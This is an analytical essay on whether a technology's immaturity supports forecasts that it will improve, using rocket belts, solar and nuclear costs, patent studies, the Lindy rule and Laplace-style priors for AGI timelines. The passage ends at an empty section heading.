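# When does a technology's immaturity support a forecast that it will improve?

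## The argument and the meanings of "immature"

The argument from immaturity is the inference that a technology will improve because it is young or unfinished. People make it about blockchains, artificial intelligence and most other technologies that do not yet work well. Forecasters have other grounds for expecting progress, such as a steady past trend or a physical limit that present machines are nowhere near. In ordinary talk, people tend to mix these grounds up with youth, which makes it hard to tell how much youth itself supports the forecast.

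The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Not even wrong*, compares two machines that both looked like expensive toys when they were new. The Wright brothers' Flyer covered 852 feet on its best flight of December 1903. The Bell Rocket Belt, a backpack that lifted its wearer on jets of superheated steam, could cover 860 feet by the early 1960s, according to Invention & Technology's *The Rocket Belt*. Their early ranges were similar, but within two years the Wrights were flying 24 miles in a single flight, and in 1909 Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel. The belt's maximum flight time has increased from 21 seconds to about 30 in the decades since.

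Evans's explanation is that engineers could see how to improve the Flyer but not the belt. In a longer 2017 essay, also called *Not even wrong*, Evans describes how replacing wood and fabric with aluminium and building more and bigger engines would lead to the large propeller planes of the next few decades. That took a lot of work, but engineers did not have to overcome any fundamental barrier. The belt burned almost a litre of fuel a second, and Evans calculates that half an hour of flight would require nearly two tonnes of fuel.

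That sum is actually too kind to the belt. A rocket that hovers without wings must hold up its unburned fuel as well as its pilot, so it burns fuel in proportion to its total weight at each moment. The belt produced up to 300 pounds of thrust and used very roughly 1% of that weight in fuel every second. For a flight of t seconds this gives

take-off weight ÷ landing weight ≈ e^(t/100)

For a 21-second flight the ratio is about 1.2, and a strong pilot can stand up under that load. For five minutes it is about 20, and for half an hour it is in the millions. Lighter materials can add a few seconds. *Oldies and Oddities*, in Smithsonian magazine, describes how the stuntman Kinnie Gibson used them to get from 21 seconds to 30.

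Evans uses the two machines to criticise two arguments about new technology. One side says that a new thing doesn't work, or looks like a toy. The other side replies that people always say that, and said it about aeroplanes. Evans calls these equal and opposite fallacies, because neither remark has any predictive value. If nearly all technologies looked like toys and were laughed at early on, whether they later succeeded or failed, then neither sign helps a forecaster tell which will succeed.

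Evans instead wants a theory of why this particular technology will or won't get better, and why people would change their habits to use it. The practical test is whether anyone knows what to do next, which Evans calls having a roadmap.

The test can give the wrong result. In 2017 Evans judged that voice interfaces had no roadmap to general use, because answering any question a person might ask would take general AI, which was a few decades away at best. Language models were answering open-ended spoken questions within about seven years. The objection to voice interfaces was only that nobody knew how to build them. The case against the belt was much stronger, because engineers had a positive reason to expect failure, which was that the fuel was too heavy to lift.

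Whether a technology improved also depends on what counts as the same technology. In 1967 a US military research agency paid Bell to develop a belt with a small jet engine in place of the rockets, and the prototype could stay up for as long as twenty minutes. According to a University of Houston essay, this version blurred the line between the rocket belt and a small airplane. Evans is right that the technology had almost no room to improve if it is defined as "a peroxide rocket on someone's back", but if it is defined as "one person flying with a machine strapped on", its flight time rose nearly sixtyfold within a decade. People usually define aviation in the looser way. Piston engines could never have powered a Boeing 707, but the jets that replaced them still count as an improvement in flight. A forecaster therefore has to fix the description of the technology before anyone knows the outcome.

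### The argument, step by step

Written out in full, the argument from immaturity runs:

1. The technology is young.
2. Young technologies have improvements that nobody has made yet.
3. Someone will find those improvements.
4. So the technology will improve.

People usually state the first and last lines of the argument and omit premises 2 and 3. In a podcast from Stanford Seed (2024), the management professor Ethan Mollick advised entrepreneurs to assume that the AI they have now is the worst they will ever use, because these are still "early, early days" and a lot is still being built. The point about building gives some support to premise 3, since it suggests that people are working on the technology, but Mollick does not state premise 2. Taken literally, his advice also claims very little, because anyone who can keep using today's model will never have to use a worse one, even if progress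 stops.

Molly White, a software engineer and critic of cryptocurrency, kept hearing blockchains defended on the grounds that it was still early days. *It's not still the early days* (White, 2022) disputes premise 1 by pointing out that Bitcoin had been in use since 2009 and Ethereum, another popular blockchain, since 2015. This is a fair objection to anyone who calls blockchains immature because they are new. It doesn't address premises 2 and 3, though, because a technology's age alone doesn't determine how much it can still improve.

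The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which can mean two different things. It could mean that every young technology has *some* improvement left, which is close to a truism and is true of the rocket belt. It could also mean that young technologies generally have *large* improvements left. That is a claim about a reference class, the set of past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses to estimate the chances in a new one. A list of aeroplanes, telephones and personal computers cannot support this claim, because everything on the list succeeded and the reference class must also include failures such as the rocket belt.

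Premise 3 holds only if people have a reason to keep looking and the money to do it. Bell ran short of both. The US Army lost interest because a 21-second flight was too short to be useful. Bell tried adding a high-speed fan to extend the flight to about a minute, but gave up because a fan that came loose would be too dangerous. Budget cuts then ended the jet version.

### Five things "immature" can mean

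Premise 1 is harder to assess than it looks because "young" and "immature" have at least five meanings in these discussions. The plainest is that few years have passed since the technology was invented. Another is little cumulative production, which gives manufacturers few chances to learn from making units. Engineers and auditors tend to mean unfinished engineering, where the parts exist but nobody has shown them working together in real use. Someone who thinks about physics may mean that performance is far below a limit, the best that known constraints allow. The gap between current performance and that limit is the room for improvement. Sometimes the word means only that forecasters have a short record of data, which may have little to do with the technology itself.

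A technology can be immature in some of these senses and mature in others, as the rocket belt was in 1970, when Bell abandoned the programme. The belt was fairly young, nine years past its first free flight. It was even less mature by production. Smithsonian magazine's *The Ill-Fated History of the Jet Pack* puts the number ever built at a handful. But its engineering was in good order, and Bell's display team had a perfect safety record after 3,000 flights. It was also close to its limit, for the reason the fuel formula gives. A forecaster who called the belt immature in 1970 would have been right about its age and production but wrong about its engineering and its room to improve, which mattered most for its future.

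On the belt's first free flight, in April 1961, the pilot travelled 113 feet in 13 seconds. By the following year the belt could fly 860 feet. Trend extrapolation means forecasting by continuing a measured past rate of change, without a model of its causes. Extrapolating from these two flights multiplies the range by 7.6 each year, which gives flights of over a mile in 1963 and over nine miles in 1964. Probably the first flight was short because Bell was being careful, and the trend ended once pilots were using the whole tank.

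What follows from calling a technology immature depends on which meaning the speaker has in mind. Judging immaturity by years since invention can even lead to the wrong forecast. The first car phones appeared in the late 1940s, and Evans argues that nobody could then have started work on making them small and cheap, because that needed the computer industry and the idea of cellular networks. Both existed by 1977, so a forecast of improvement was much more likely to be right then, even though the mobile phone was thirty years older.

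When "immature" means that the engineering is unfinished, it is often a warning. The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from GAO, the office that audits US federal spending, links technologies that are less mature than recommended to delays and cost increases. GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) had already found that managers of defence projects sometimes had little choice but to accept immature technologies and hope they would mature. Neither finding means that the technologies failed to improve, but they improved late or at a higher price, and a buyer who had counted on improvement because the technology was still at an early stage would have borne the delay or the extra cost.

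Some data on energy technology support the more hopeful reading. The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks almost 400 designs and components that are not yet on the market, and finds that around 40% have moved up its maturity scale since 2020, for instance from a large prototype to a demonstration, compared with only 20% of designs that were already commercially available in 2020. The comparison is rough, because the steps after commercial availability have more to do with markets and costs than with engineering. Also, around 60% of the unfinished designs had not moved up at all.

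### Four things "improve" can mean

The conclusion is as ambiguous as the first premise. "It will improve" may mean that the technology will improve at least somewhat, that it will improve at a given rate, that its performance will reach a given threshold, or that it will become useful.

The rocket belt did improve, so the argument from immaturity was correct about it in the weakest sense. But its improvement rate, the yearly percentage change in cost or performance on a stated measure, was low. Flight time rose from 21 seconds in 1962 to 30 in the mid-1990s, or about 1% a year. At that pace the belt would need another sixty-odd years to reach the one minute Bell was aiming for with its fan, if the physics allowed it.

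Usefulness is a separate matter. The jet version's flight time of twenty minutes was well past the one-minute mark, but it was so loud that it was little use for surveillance, one of the jobs the Army had wanted a flying soldier for. The ordinary rocket belt was very useful to Gibson, who reportedly earned $1.4 million for forty flights on Michael Jackson's 1992 concert tour.

People who have established that a technology will improve somewhat often go on as if they had shown that it will improve *enough*. A little probability shows how big that step is. Reaching a threshold above present performance requires some improvement, so

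P(reaches threshold) = P(some improvement) × P(reaches threshold, given some improvement)

Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a technology will improve, and thinks that if it does, there is a 10% chance it will improve enough to reach some threshold. The chance of reaching the threshold is then 9%. Now the forecaster learns that the technology is very young and becomes certain that it will improve. If nothing else changes, the chance of reaching the threshold rises only to 10%. The increase is small because the forecaster was already nearly sure of some improvement, since almost any technology that people are still working on gets a bit better.

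Youth would matter more than this only if it also raised the second factor, by being evidence that the remaining improvements are large or will come quickly. A known limit, a long, steady trend and a known bottleneck all bear directly on that. A bottleneck is the component, input or unsolved problem that currently limits the performance of the whole. The belt's bottleneck was fuel weight, which work on the valves or the harness would not have fixed.

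Critics of AI have been making a version of this complaint since the 1960s. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) discusses the first-step fallacy, the assumption that any gain in a program, however trivial, is progress along a continuum that ends in AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus borrowed the term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The comparison illustrates well how a technology can improve and still be unable to reach the threshold, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular machine is in that position. The perceptron, a simple learning machine from 1958, attracted some wildly inflated predictions, yet Mitchell describes it as a rudimentary precursor of the deep neural networks behind modern AI.

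A forecaster who is right about the threshold may still be badly wrong about the date. In *Timing Technology*, an essay on why start-ups fail, Gwern observes that forecasts are often surprisingly good about what is possible but much worse about when it will happen. Even successful technologies such as solar panels, lithium-ion batteries and LEDs took between 10 and 30 years to get from first prototype to commercial sale, according to the IEA's *Innovation needs in the Sustainable Development Scenario*. An investor who needs a return in five years therefore has to forecast when a technology will reach the threshold as well as whether it will.

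A technology can also improve on the measure that engineers watch while getting worse for the people using it. In *It was the best of times, etc*, Robin Sloan (2026) accepts the slogan that today's AI is the worst it will ever be, but only on what Sloan calls the narrow technical dimension. Sloan argues that chatbots feel clean in 2026 because advertisers and tricksters have not caught up with them yet, much as they had not caught up with Google in 1999. That they will catch up is a guess, though the history of email gives it some weight. Some economic predictions about AI can already be checked. In May 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the company's technological predictions from 2022 had been "roughly right" and its social and economic ones "pretty wrong" (TechCentral, *Sam Altman plays down AI 'jobs apocalypse' fears*). Altman had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level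 white-collar jobs by then.

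## What a technology's age alone can tell a forecaster

Nuclear power and solar cells came into use within two years of each other. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use in 1958, powering the Vanguard I satellite. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares their prices. In 1956 a solar module cost $256 per watt of capacity, or about $1,910 in 2013 money. By 2013 the price was 82 cents, a fall by a factor of about 2,330. The cost of electricity from new American nuclear plants varied a lot, but over roughly the same decades it generally rose by a factor of two or three.

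A forecaster in 1960 who knew only the ages of the two technologies would have had to make the same forecast for both. The best single forecast, that both prices would fall about 34-fold, would have been wrong by a factor of about 70 in each case, using the lower figure for nuclear. Farmer and Lafond warn against reading their figures as a comparison of full costs. The gap between solar and nuclear would be smaller for complete solar installations, because their other parts have not become cheaper as fast as the modules, but it would still be very large.

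Nuclear power also shows that the cost of a young technology can rise. Premise 2 of the argument from immaturity, that young technologies have improvements nobody has made yet, may well have been true of reactors in 1960, but they got more expensive anyway. For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three, according to a study that Farmer and Lafond cite. One technology can't show how often costs rise in early commercial use, although GAO's findings on immature defence technologies are similar. But the nuclear forecasters were too optimistic even though they knew far more about reactors than how old the technology was.

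Farmer and Lafond's other example is an old technology, coal. Its price has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, while the two young technologies moved a long way in opposite directions. If that pattern were general, youth would be a reason to widen the range of a forecast, not to make it more hopeful, but three cases are too few to establish this.

### Do newer technologies improve faster?

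Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, tested the hypothesis that technology domains with newer patents improve faster. They studied 28 domains, including solar cells, integrated circuits, genome sequencing and milling machines. They took each domain's improvement rate from an exponential curve fitted to the history of a performance measure that a buyer would care about, such as watts per dollar for solar cells. The rates ranged from about 3% to over 90% a year. They measured how new each domain was by the average publication year of its US patents from 1976 to mid-2013.

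In the data, newer domains tended to improve faster. The correlation between newness and improvement rate was 0.54, with a p-value of 0.003, so a correlation this strong would rarely arise by chance. Newness accounts for only about 29% of the variation in improvement rates (0.54 squared). Guesses that used the average rate for every domain would typically be off by about 17 percentage points a year on the logarithmic scale that Benson and Magee use. Adjusting each guess for newness would reduce the typical error to about 14.

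Other features of the patents predicted the improvement rate better. The strongest predictor was how often other inventors cited a domain's patents within three years of publication, with a correlation of 0.76. The average date of the patents that a domain's own patents cited came next, at 0.72, though this measure partly includes newness itself. The average age of those cited patents had a correlation of −0.59, so domains that drew on more recent work tended to improve faster. All three measures relate to how quickly inventors take up each other's ideas. The number of patents, which Benson and Magee used as a measure of effort, had no statistically significant relation to the improvement rate.

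Newness seems to add something to early citations, the best of these predictors. Early citations alone explain 53% of the variation, and adding newness raises that to 64%. Benson and Magee (2016), in *Correction*, estimate the extra effect at about 1.5 percentage points of yearly improvement for each year later the average publication date is. The p-value was 0.05, the usual cut-off.

However, the average publication year of a domain's patents depends on when inventors were most active as well as on when the technology began. If a technology that existed before 1976 gets the same number of patents every year until mid-2013, its average publication date is late 1994. If patenting in an equally old technology doubles every five years, its average date is in 2006. These dates nearly match the lowest and highest averages among the 28 domains, so in principle all of the variation in "newness"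 could arise between technologies of the same age. Fast improvement also probably attracts patents, which would mean that part of the correlation runs from improvement to newness.

Benson and Magee suggest two reasons for the correlation. One is that technology as a whole may be speeding up, so technologies that start later improve faster. The other, which they call Darwinian, is that inventors are always working on many possible new technologies, and people will probably keep developing only the ones that improve faster than what already exists. Those are the ones that accumulate patents, spread, and attract researchers who study technological change. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because technologies that succeeded were more likely to be noticed and studied.

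Suppose inventors start 100 new technologies, of which 10 can improve by 30% a year and 90 by only 3%. Companies soon drop the slow ones, because existing products are better and the newcomers aren't catching up. Twenty years later, a researcher gathers data on the remaining 10 and finds that young technologies improve by 30% a year. But someone who had picked one of the original 100 at random would have had a 10% chance of picking a fast one, and the average rate across all 100 was 5.7%. Slow improvement is less likely to remove an old technology from the data. Milling machines, for example, can stay in it however slowly they improve, because factories still need them.

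The correlation with newness can be real among technologies that people have already kept and developed, yet provide very little evidence about a technology chosen before its success is known, which is when people tend to argue from immaturity. Benson and Magee repeatedly split their 28 domains into random halves to check that the result didn't depend on a handful of them, and the correlation held up fairly well. This check can't remove the selection effect, though, because every domain in both halves consisted of technologies that people had already kept and developed.

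### How often young technologies fail

A fairer reference class would be a list of promising technologies that somebody drew up before knowing how they would turn out. The consultancy Gartner has published such lists since 1995. Its analysts place each technology on a curve called the hype cycle, which climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and then rises gently to a plateau where the technology is in ordinary use. The curve is a kind of argument from immaturity, since it makes disappointment look like a stage on the way to success.

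The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of these lists and described, in an article for Predictive Analytics World, how differently some technologies on the 1995 list fared. Object-oriented programming became so common that nobody remarks on it any more, "emergent computing" disappeared from view, and speech recognition, which had looked nearly ready, took decades longer to mature. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), an article in The Economist, extended Mullany's work with Gartner's data on dozens of technologies and some calculations of its own. It found that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide adoption, and estimated that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not rise again.

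Someone who defends a disappointing technology by saying its problems are temporary is relying on a recovery that happens about 40% of the time. David Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrency, thinks it particularly silly to bring up the hype cycle at the bottom of the trough, because nobody yet has evidence that the technology will recover. He also writes that "most new technologies go nowhere", which is probably right for new technologies in general. Gartner's analysts list only technologies that have already attracted attention, and the many inventions that never did are likely to have done worse.

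The 40% measures adoption, and a technology can improve without being adopted, as the jet version of the rocket belt did. The figure is also probably a bit too low, because some technologies still in the trough in 2024 may yet climb out. Speech recognition, for example, would have counted as a failure for a long time. The lists also omit some successes, since Mullany found that Gartner had failed to spot most of the important technologies adopted since 2000 while they were young.

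### How long a trend will last

Age might also help a forecaster estimate how much longer a technology will keep improving at a steady pace. The Lindy rule is to expect something of unknown lifetime to last about as long again as it has already lasted. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, traces the name to the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who took it from an anecdote about comedians' careers set in a delicatessen called Lindy's.

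The astrophysicist Richard Gott published an argument in 1993 that leads to a precise version of the rule. Suppose a trend has lasted T years so far, and the present is a random moment in its life, as likely to be near the end as near the beginning. Let f be the fraction of the trend's life that is already over. Then f is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least t more years if its whole life is at least T + t years, which is the same as saying that f is no more than T/(T + t). Since f is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the chance of that is T/(T + t) as well:

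P(trend lasts at least t more years) = T/(T + t)

Setting t equal to T gives one half, so the trend has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. Gott first used this reasoning on a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. With a 50% chance, f lies between a quarter and three quarters, which would put the wall's remaining life between a third of its age and three times its age, or 2⅔ to 24 years. The wall came down 20 years after his visit.

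Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) applies the Lindy rule to AI. Alexander agrees with the common response to graphs of AI progress, that exponential growth always flattens out eventually, but replies that this doesn't tell anyone when it will happen. He argues that the Lindy rule should be the default for a trend nobody understands. Most people date the current run of AI progress from about 2019, which makes it seven years old. Under the rule, it has a 7/9 chance (78%) of lasting at least two more years and an even chance of lasting at least another seven.

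Alexander uses the rule against people who expect progress to stop soon, and for a seven-year-old trend it does give a fairly hopeful answer. For somebody who wants to argue from immaturity, it is bad news. The younger the trend, the sooner it should be expected to end:

| Age of trend | Chance of 2 more years | Chance of 5 more years | Chance of 10 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33% | 17% | 9% |
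| 3 years | 60% | 38% | 23% |
| 7 years | 78% | 58% | 41% |
| 20 years | 91% | 80% | 67% |
| 50 years | 96% | 91% | 83% |

The formula uses the age of the trend, which can be much less than the age of the technology. AI has been a field of research since the 1950s, but the trend Alexander has in mind started in 2019. The formula gives an old technology with a young trend the same short forecast as a new technology.

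A trend that is forecast to end soon may still bring a large improvement, because young trends may also be faster. Compare a three-year-old trend of 40% a year with a thirty-year-old trend of 10% a year. If each lasts exactly as long again, the first multiplies performance by 2.7 and the second by 17. Over the next five years, however, the older trend multiplies performance by only 1.6, while the younger one still reaches 2.7 even though it stops after three years. A buyer with a five-year horizon could therefore reasonably prefer the younger technology because of its measured rate of 40%, despite its youth.

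### How far to trust the Lindy rule

The formula needs a starting date, and AI has several possible ones. Alexander admits that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary choice. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists landmarks on the road to today's language models and uses two of them for a different forecast, of when the next breakthrough of the same size will come. Counted from 2017, language models are nine years old, so the rule gives an even chance of something equally revolutionary within nine years. Counting from the start of modern deep learning, in about 2010, gives an even chance within sixteen years.

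The same list includes possible starting dates for the current trend in AI progress. Counting from 2017 changes the chance of the trend ending within two years from 22% to 18%. Counting from 2010 gives 11%, and counting from multi-layer neural networks in 1967 gives 3%. If a new trend began in 2024, when models started to work through problems in long chains of reasoning, the chance is 50%. Each date marks a real change in how AI works, and the rule doesn't determine which to use.

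Gott's assumption that the present is a random moment in the trend's life is also doubtful for technologies, because people ask about a technology when it is in the news rather than at a random time. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* points out that if the number of people in a position to ask grows exponentially, half of all the people who ever ask will do so during the last doubling before the trend ends. If the number doubles every three years, the trend will typically have about three years left when someone asks, whether it began five years ago or fifty.

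The physicist Carlton Caves has a more basic objection. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts Gott's formula for something whose age nobody knows, but not once the age is known. At any random moment about half of all the trends under way will be in the first half of their lives, and this is true however long trends usually last. It doesn't follow that half of the *seven-year-old* trends will last another seven years. To know that, a forecaster needs to know how many trends reach seven and how many of those reach fourteen. If S(x) is the share of trends that last at least x years, the correct formula is

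P(trend lasts at least t more years) = S(T + t)/S(T)

This agrees with Gott's result only if S(x) is proportional to 1/x, so that half as many trends last at least twenty years as last at least ten, and a quarter as many last at least forty. Gott's argument gives no reason to think it is. In the extreme case where every trend lasted exactly ten years, a seven-year-old trend would have three years left and no chance of lasting another seven.

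To illustrate the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in the University of New Mexico's physics department in 1999. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves picked the six that were over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it wouldn't live that long, with odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott refused, saying that the rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the whole sample. By the middle of 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won $6,000.

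Gott's reply to the bet in effect concedes that the rule doesn't work for dogs picked for being old. It wouldn't work for puppies either, and asking about a young technology is like asking about a puppy. Caves concludes that the rule is suitable only when nobody can identify any time scale for the thing in question. Dogs have an obvious one in their lifespan. The Chicago Cubs had one too, because players and owners turn over in much less than a century. In 2008 the Cubs had not won baseball's World Series for 99 years, and Gott's rule gave them an even chance of waiting at least another 99, but they won in 2016. Technologies usually have time scales as well, such as the number of years before engineers reach a physical limit or investors run out of money. Alexander doesn't really disagree. The essay recommends understanding the process if possible, and offers the Lindy rule to people who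 insist on treating AI as a black box.

Gott has tested the rule and got good results, which may seem to conflict with the example of the dogs. On the day the 1993 paper came out, 44 plays were running on and off Broadway. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within the ranges that Gott's formula gave with 95% confidence. For 313 world leaders in power on the same day, the success rate was 94%. The rule does well partly because its ranges are so wide. It predicts a remaining lifetime between 1/39 of the present age and 39 times the present age. For the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old, Gott therefore forecast between about three and 4,800 more years.

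Ord shows that a forecast can be well calibrated, meaning right as often as it should be, and still be badly inaccurate. Suppose everybody lives to exactly 80, and we forecast each person's remaining years by the Lindy rule. The rule predicts ten more years for a ten-year-old, who has 70 left, and 70 more for a 70-year-old, who has ten left. If there are equal numbers of people at every age, half of the forecasts are too low and half are too high, so the rule looks balanced, but it is wrong by 40 years on average. The argument from immaturity concerns young technologies, and in this example every forecast for somebody under 40 is too low. A good record across technologies of all ages would therefore not show that the rule works for young ones.

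Ord also supplies a better reason than Gott's for expecting something like the rule to hold. Suppose that every trend has a constant risk of ending in any given year, but that the risk is different for different trends, and the forecaster doesn't know what it is for this one. Fragile trends tend to end early. A trend that has lasted a long time is therefore probably one of the robust ones, and will probably go on for longer. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be anything from zero up to some maximum K, the share of trends that last at least x years is

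S(x) = (1 − e^(−Kx))/(Kx)

For large x this is very close to 1/(Kx), the shape that Gott's formula needs. The trend doesn't have to get sturdier with age, since only the forecaster's knowledge of it changes. A young trend is a worse bet than an old one only because its shorter history gives less evidence that it isn't fragile.

The approximation understates how likely very young trends are to last. If K is 0.5, the most fragile trends have about a 39% chance of ending each year. The exact formula then gives a seven-year-old trend a 79% chance of lasting two more years, almost the same as Gott's 78%. It gives a one-year-old trend a 66% chance, twice Gott's 33%. Younger trends are still less likely to last than older ones, but the difference is much smaller than the table above suggests.

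The result also depends on the risk staying constant. If each trend's risk of ending grows in proportion to its age, as it might when engineers use up the easy improvements first, Ord shows that the chance of survival is squared. A seven-year-old trend then has a (7/9)², or about 60%, chance of lasting two more years, and its chance of ending within that time rises from 22% to 40%. The writer Nassim Taleb has suggested another model, in which a thing's health varies at random until it hits zero. Under that model, the chance of survival is the square root of 7/9, so the chance of ending within two years is 12%. Ord points out that people who state the rule loosely may also be mixing up two versions of it. In Gott's version, the *median* remaining life equals the present age, while the average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. If the *average* equals the present age instead,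 the squared formula applies and the chance of ending is again 40%.

So a careful user of the Lindy rule could put the chance of AI's current trend ending within two years anywhere from 12% to 40%, even with the same start date. Under all of these versions, an older trend is more likely to continue, and Ord's model gives a sensible reason why. That is about all a forecaster can learn from age when nothing else is known. The pattern does not hold for a trend close to a known limit, because every further year of progress brings the end nearer.

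### When there have only been failures

Often the argument from immaturity is about something that a technology hasn't managed to do at all yet. Then there is no trend to extend, only a run of failures, and the forecaster wants to know how much those failures should count. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on a version of this problem in the early nineteenth century. Suppose that each attempt has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first attempt every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the probability of n failures in a row is 1/(n + 1), and the probability of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next attempt fails, so after n failures

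P(next attempt succeeds) = 1/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which Ord shows is the Lindy rule with separate attempts instead of continuous time. The chance that a run of n failures continues for at least m more attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 1 + m), which has the same form as T/(T + t).

When a technology is young, its failures so far are not much evidence against it. This is probably the best support that age alone gives the argument from immaturity. After two failures the chance of success on the next attempt is 25%, and after 48 failures it is 2%. A sceptic who says "people have tried this and it doesn't work" therefore has a weak case after two failed attempts and a fairly strong one after 48.

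Laplace's rule gives the first attempt at anything a 50% chance of success, and two failures lower this only to 25%. For most ambitious technologies, a starting chance of 50% is far too high. One example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defines as a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. If each year counts as one attempt, a forecaster using Laplace's rule in 1956, when AI became a field of research, would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within one year and a 91% chance within ten.

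Davidson's report, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, identifies severe problems with using Laplace's rule in this way and puts a more flexible version in its place. In Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, a guide to the report, the main change is that the forecaster chooses the probability of success on the first trial instead of accepting 50%. Call that probability p. In the simplest version of the method, the chance of success after n failures is

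P(next attempt succeeds) = 1/(n + 1/p)

With p equal to one half, this is Laplace's rule, and 64 years of failure bring the yearly chance of success down from 50% to 1.5%. If p is instead 1 in 300, the chance of AGI is 0.33% in the first year and has dropped only to 1 in 364, or 0.27%, by 2020, after the same 64 failures. The forecast barely changes because a forecaster who expected success to take a very long time isn't surprised by 64 years without it. Failures lower the forecast much only when there have been roughly as many of them as the forecaster expected before a success.

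A young technology has few past attempts, which keeps the estimate from falling far below its starting value but can never raise it above that value. A forecaster who starts at one in 300 and points out that the technology is young still has an estimate of roughly one in 300. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the starting value. A starting value of one in 300 gives about a 4% chance of AGI arriving between 2021 and 2036, while Laplace's rule gives 20%. Davidson's central estimate was about 8% by 2036, and other choices that Davidson considered plausible gave between 1% and 18%.

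Davidson chose the starting values using common sense and reference classes from the history of technology. Reference classes are the right source, but they have the same selection effect as Benson and Magee's data, since historians write much more about ambitious projects that worked than about those that didn't. A forecaster who draws on a list of famous successes will set the starting value too high, and a young technology won't have had enough failures to correct the mistake.

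A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* goes further and argues that it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial" at AGI, let alone to give it a probability. Doubt about the starting date matters less here than it did for the Lindy rule. With p, the chance of success in the first year, again set at one in 300, moving the start of serious attempts from 1956 to 2010 only raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from about 4% to 5%. The objection is much more damaging to the choice of p, because nobody ever observes p and the forecast is nearly proportional to it.

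The commenter also has a smaller quibble, that AGI may come in degrees. For a young technology, this could be the larger problem. The method classes each year as either a success or a failure, so a year in which programs come very close to human ability counts as a failure, just as 1957 does.

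## Room for improvement: limits and S-curves

A forecaster can sometimes work out from physics how much better a technology could get, but can't tell from its age. A 60-watt incandescent bulb gives about 800 lumens, the unit for how bright light looks to the human eye, or about 13 lumens per watt. A typical LED bulb is as bright using 8.5 watts, so it gives about 94 lumens per watt.

The eye is most sensitive to green light with a wavelength of 555 nanometres, and one watt of light at that wavelength amounts to 683 lumens. A lamp that turned all its electricity into that light would give 683 lumens per watt, but few people want to live in green light. For white light spread evenly across the visible range, from 400 to 700 nanometres, the eye's sensitivity averages about 35.6% of its peak. A white lamp that wasted nothing would therefore give

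683 × 0.356 ≈ 243 lumens per watt

So LED bulbs have room to get about 2.6 times better. That figure is approximate, because a lamp can exceed 243 lumens per watt and still look white if it leaves out the deepest reds and violets, which the eye hardly notices.

By the same calculation, the filament bulb had room to get 18 times better, but it never came close. A filament shines because it is hot, and most of what it gives off is invisible heat. A hotter filament wastes less energy, but tungsten melts at about 3,400°C, and even a filament about to melt would give only around 50 lumens per watt. This limit is specific to the filament design and doesn't apply to LEDs, which don't rely on heat to produce light.

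Progress can also stop because buyers won't pay for more of it. Somebody who uses a bulb for three hours a day and pays 17 cents per kilowatt-hour saves about $9.60 a year by replacing the filament bulb with the LED. Replacing the LED with a perfect lamp would save only about another dollar a year. Most airliners today cruise about as fast as the Boeing 707 did in 1958, for a similar reason. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for 27 years, but too few people would pay the fares.

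A technology stops improving at whichever of these limits it meets first, but only the physical one is permanent. Engineers can switch to another design, and buyers may want more if the price falls or somebody finds a new use. Lamps can therefore be far below their limit even when filaments are not, so a forecaster who says a technology is far below its limit needs to specify which limit.

### Birds and brains

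For many technologies, nobody can calculate a limit. People then often point to an existence proof, something in nature that already does the job. Birds were the existence proof for flight, and brains are the usual one for machine intelligence.

Birds show that physics allows heavier-than-air flight, so a flying machine could in principle perform at least as well as a bird. They don't show how much better a machine could perform, how to build one, or when anyone will. Aeroplanes soon flew faster than any bird. But people had watched birds for thousands of years before the Wright brothers, and inventors who copied flapping wings mostly failed.

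Birds didn't prove that a machine could carry a person, because the heaviest flying birds weigh less than 20 kilograms. A bird scaled up to twice the length would weigh eight times as much but have only four times the wing area. To stay up it would have to fly about 1.4 times as fast, which would take about 11 times the power from muscles only eight times as heavy, and this shortfall grows with size. Aeroplanes overcame it with petrol engines, which deliver far more power per kilogram than muscle.

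The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a physical object can do everything that human intelligence does on very little power. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks machine intelligence is physically impossible, unless they also think that brains do something no machine could copy. But it doesn't show that a particular design, such as a language model running on silicon chips, has enough room to improve to that level, just as the flight of birds doesn't show how far the rocket belt can improve. We also can't infer from the brain's existence how long engineers will need. They may need far less time than the more than 500 million years that evolution took to get from the first nervous systems to human brains, but we don't know how much less.

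### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

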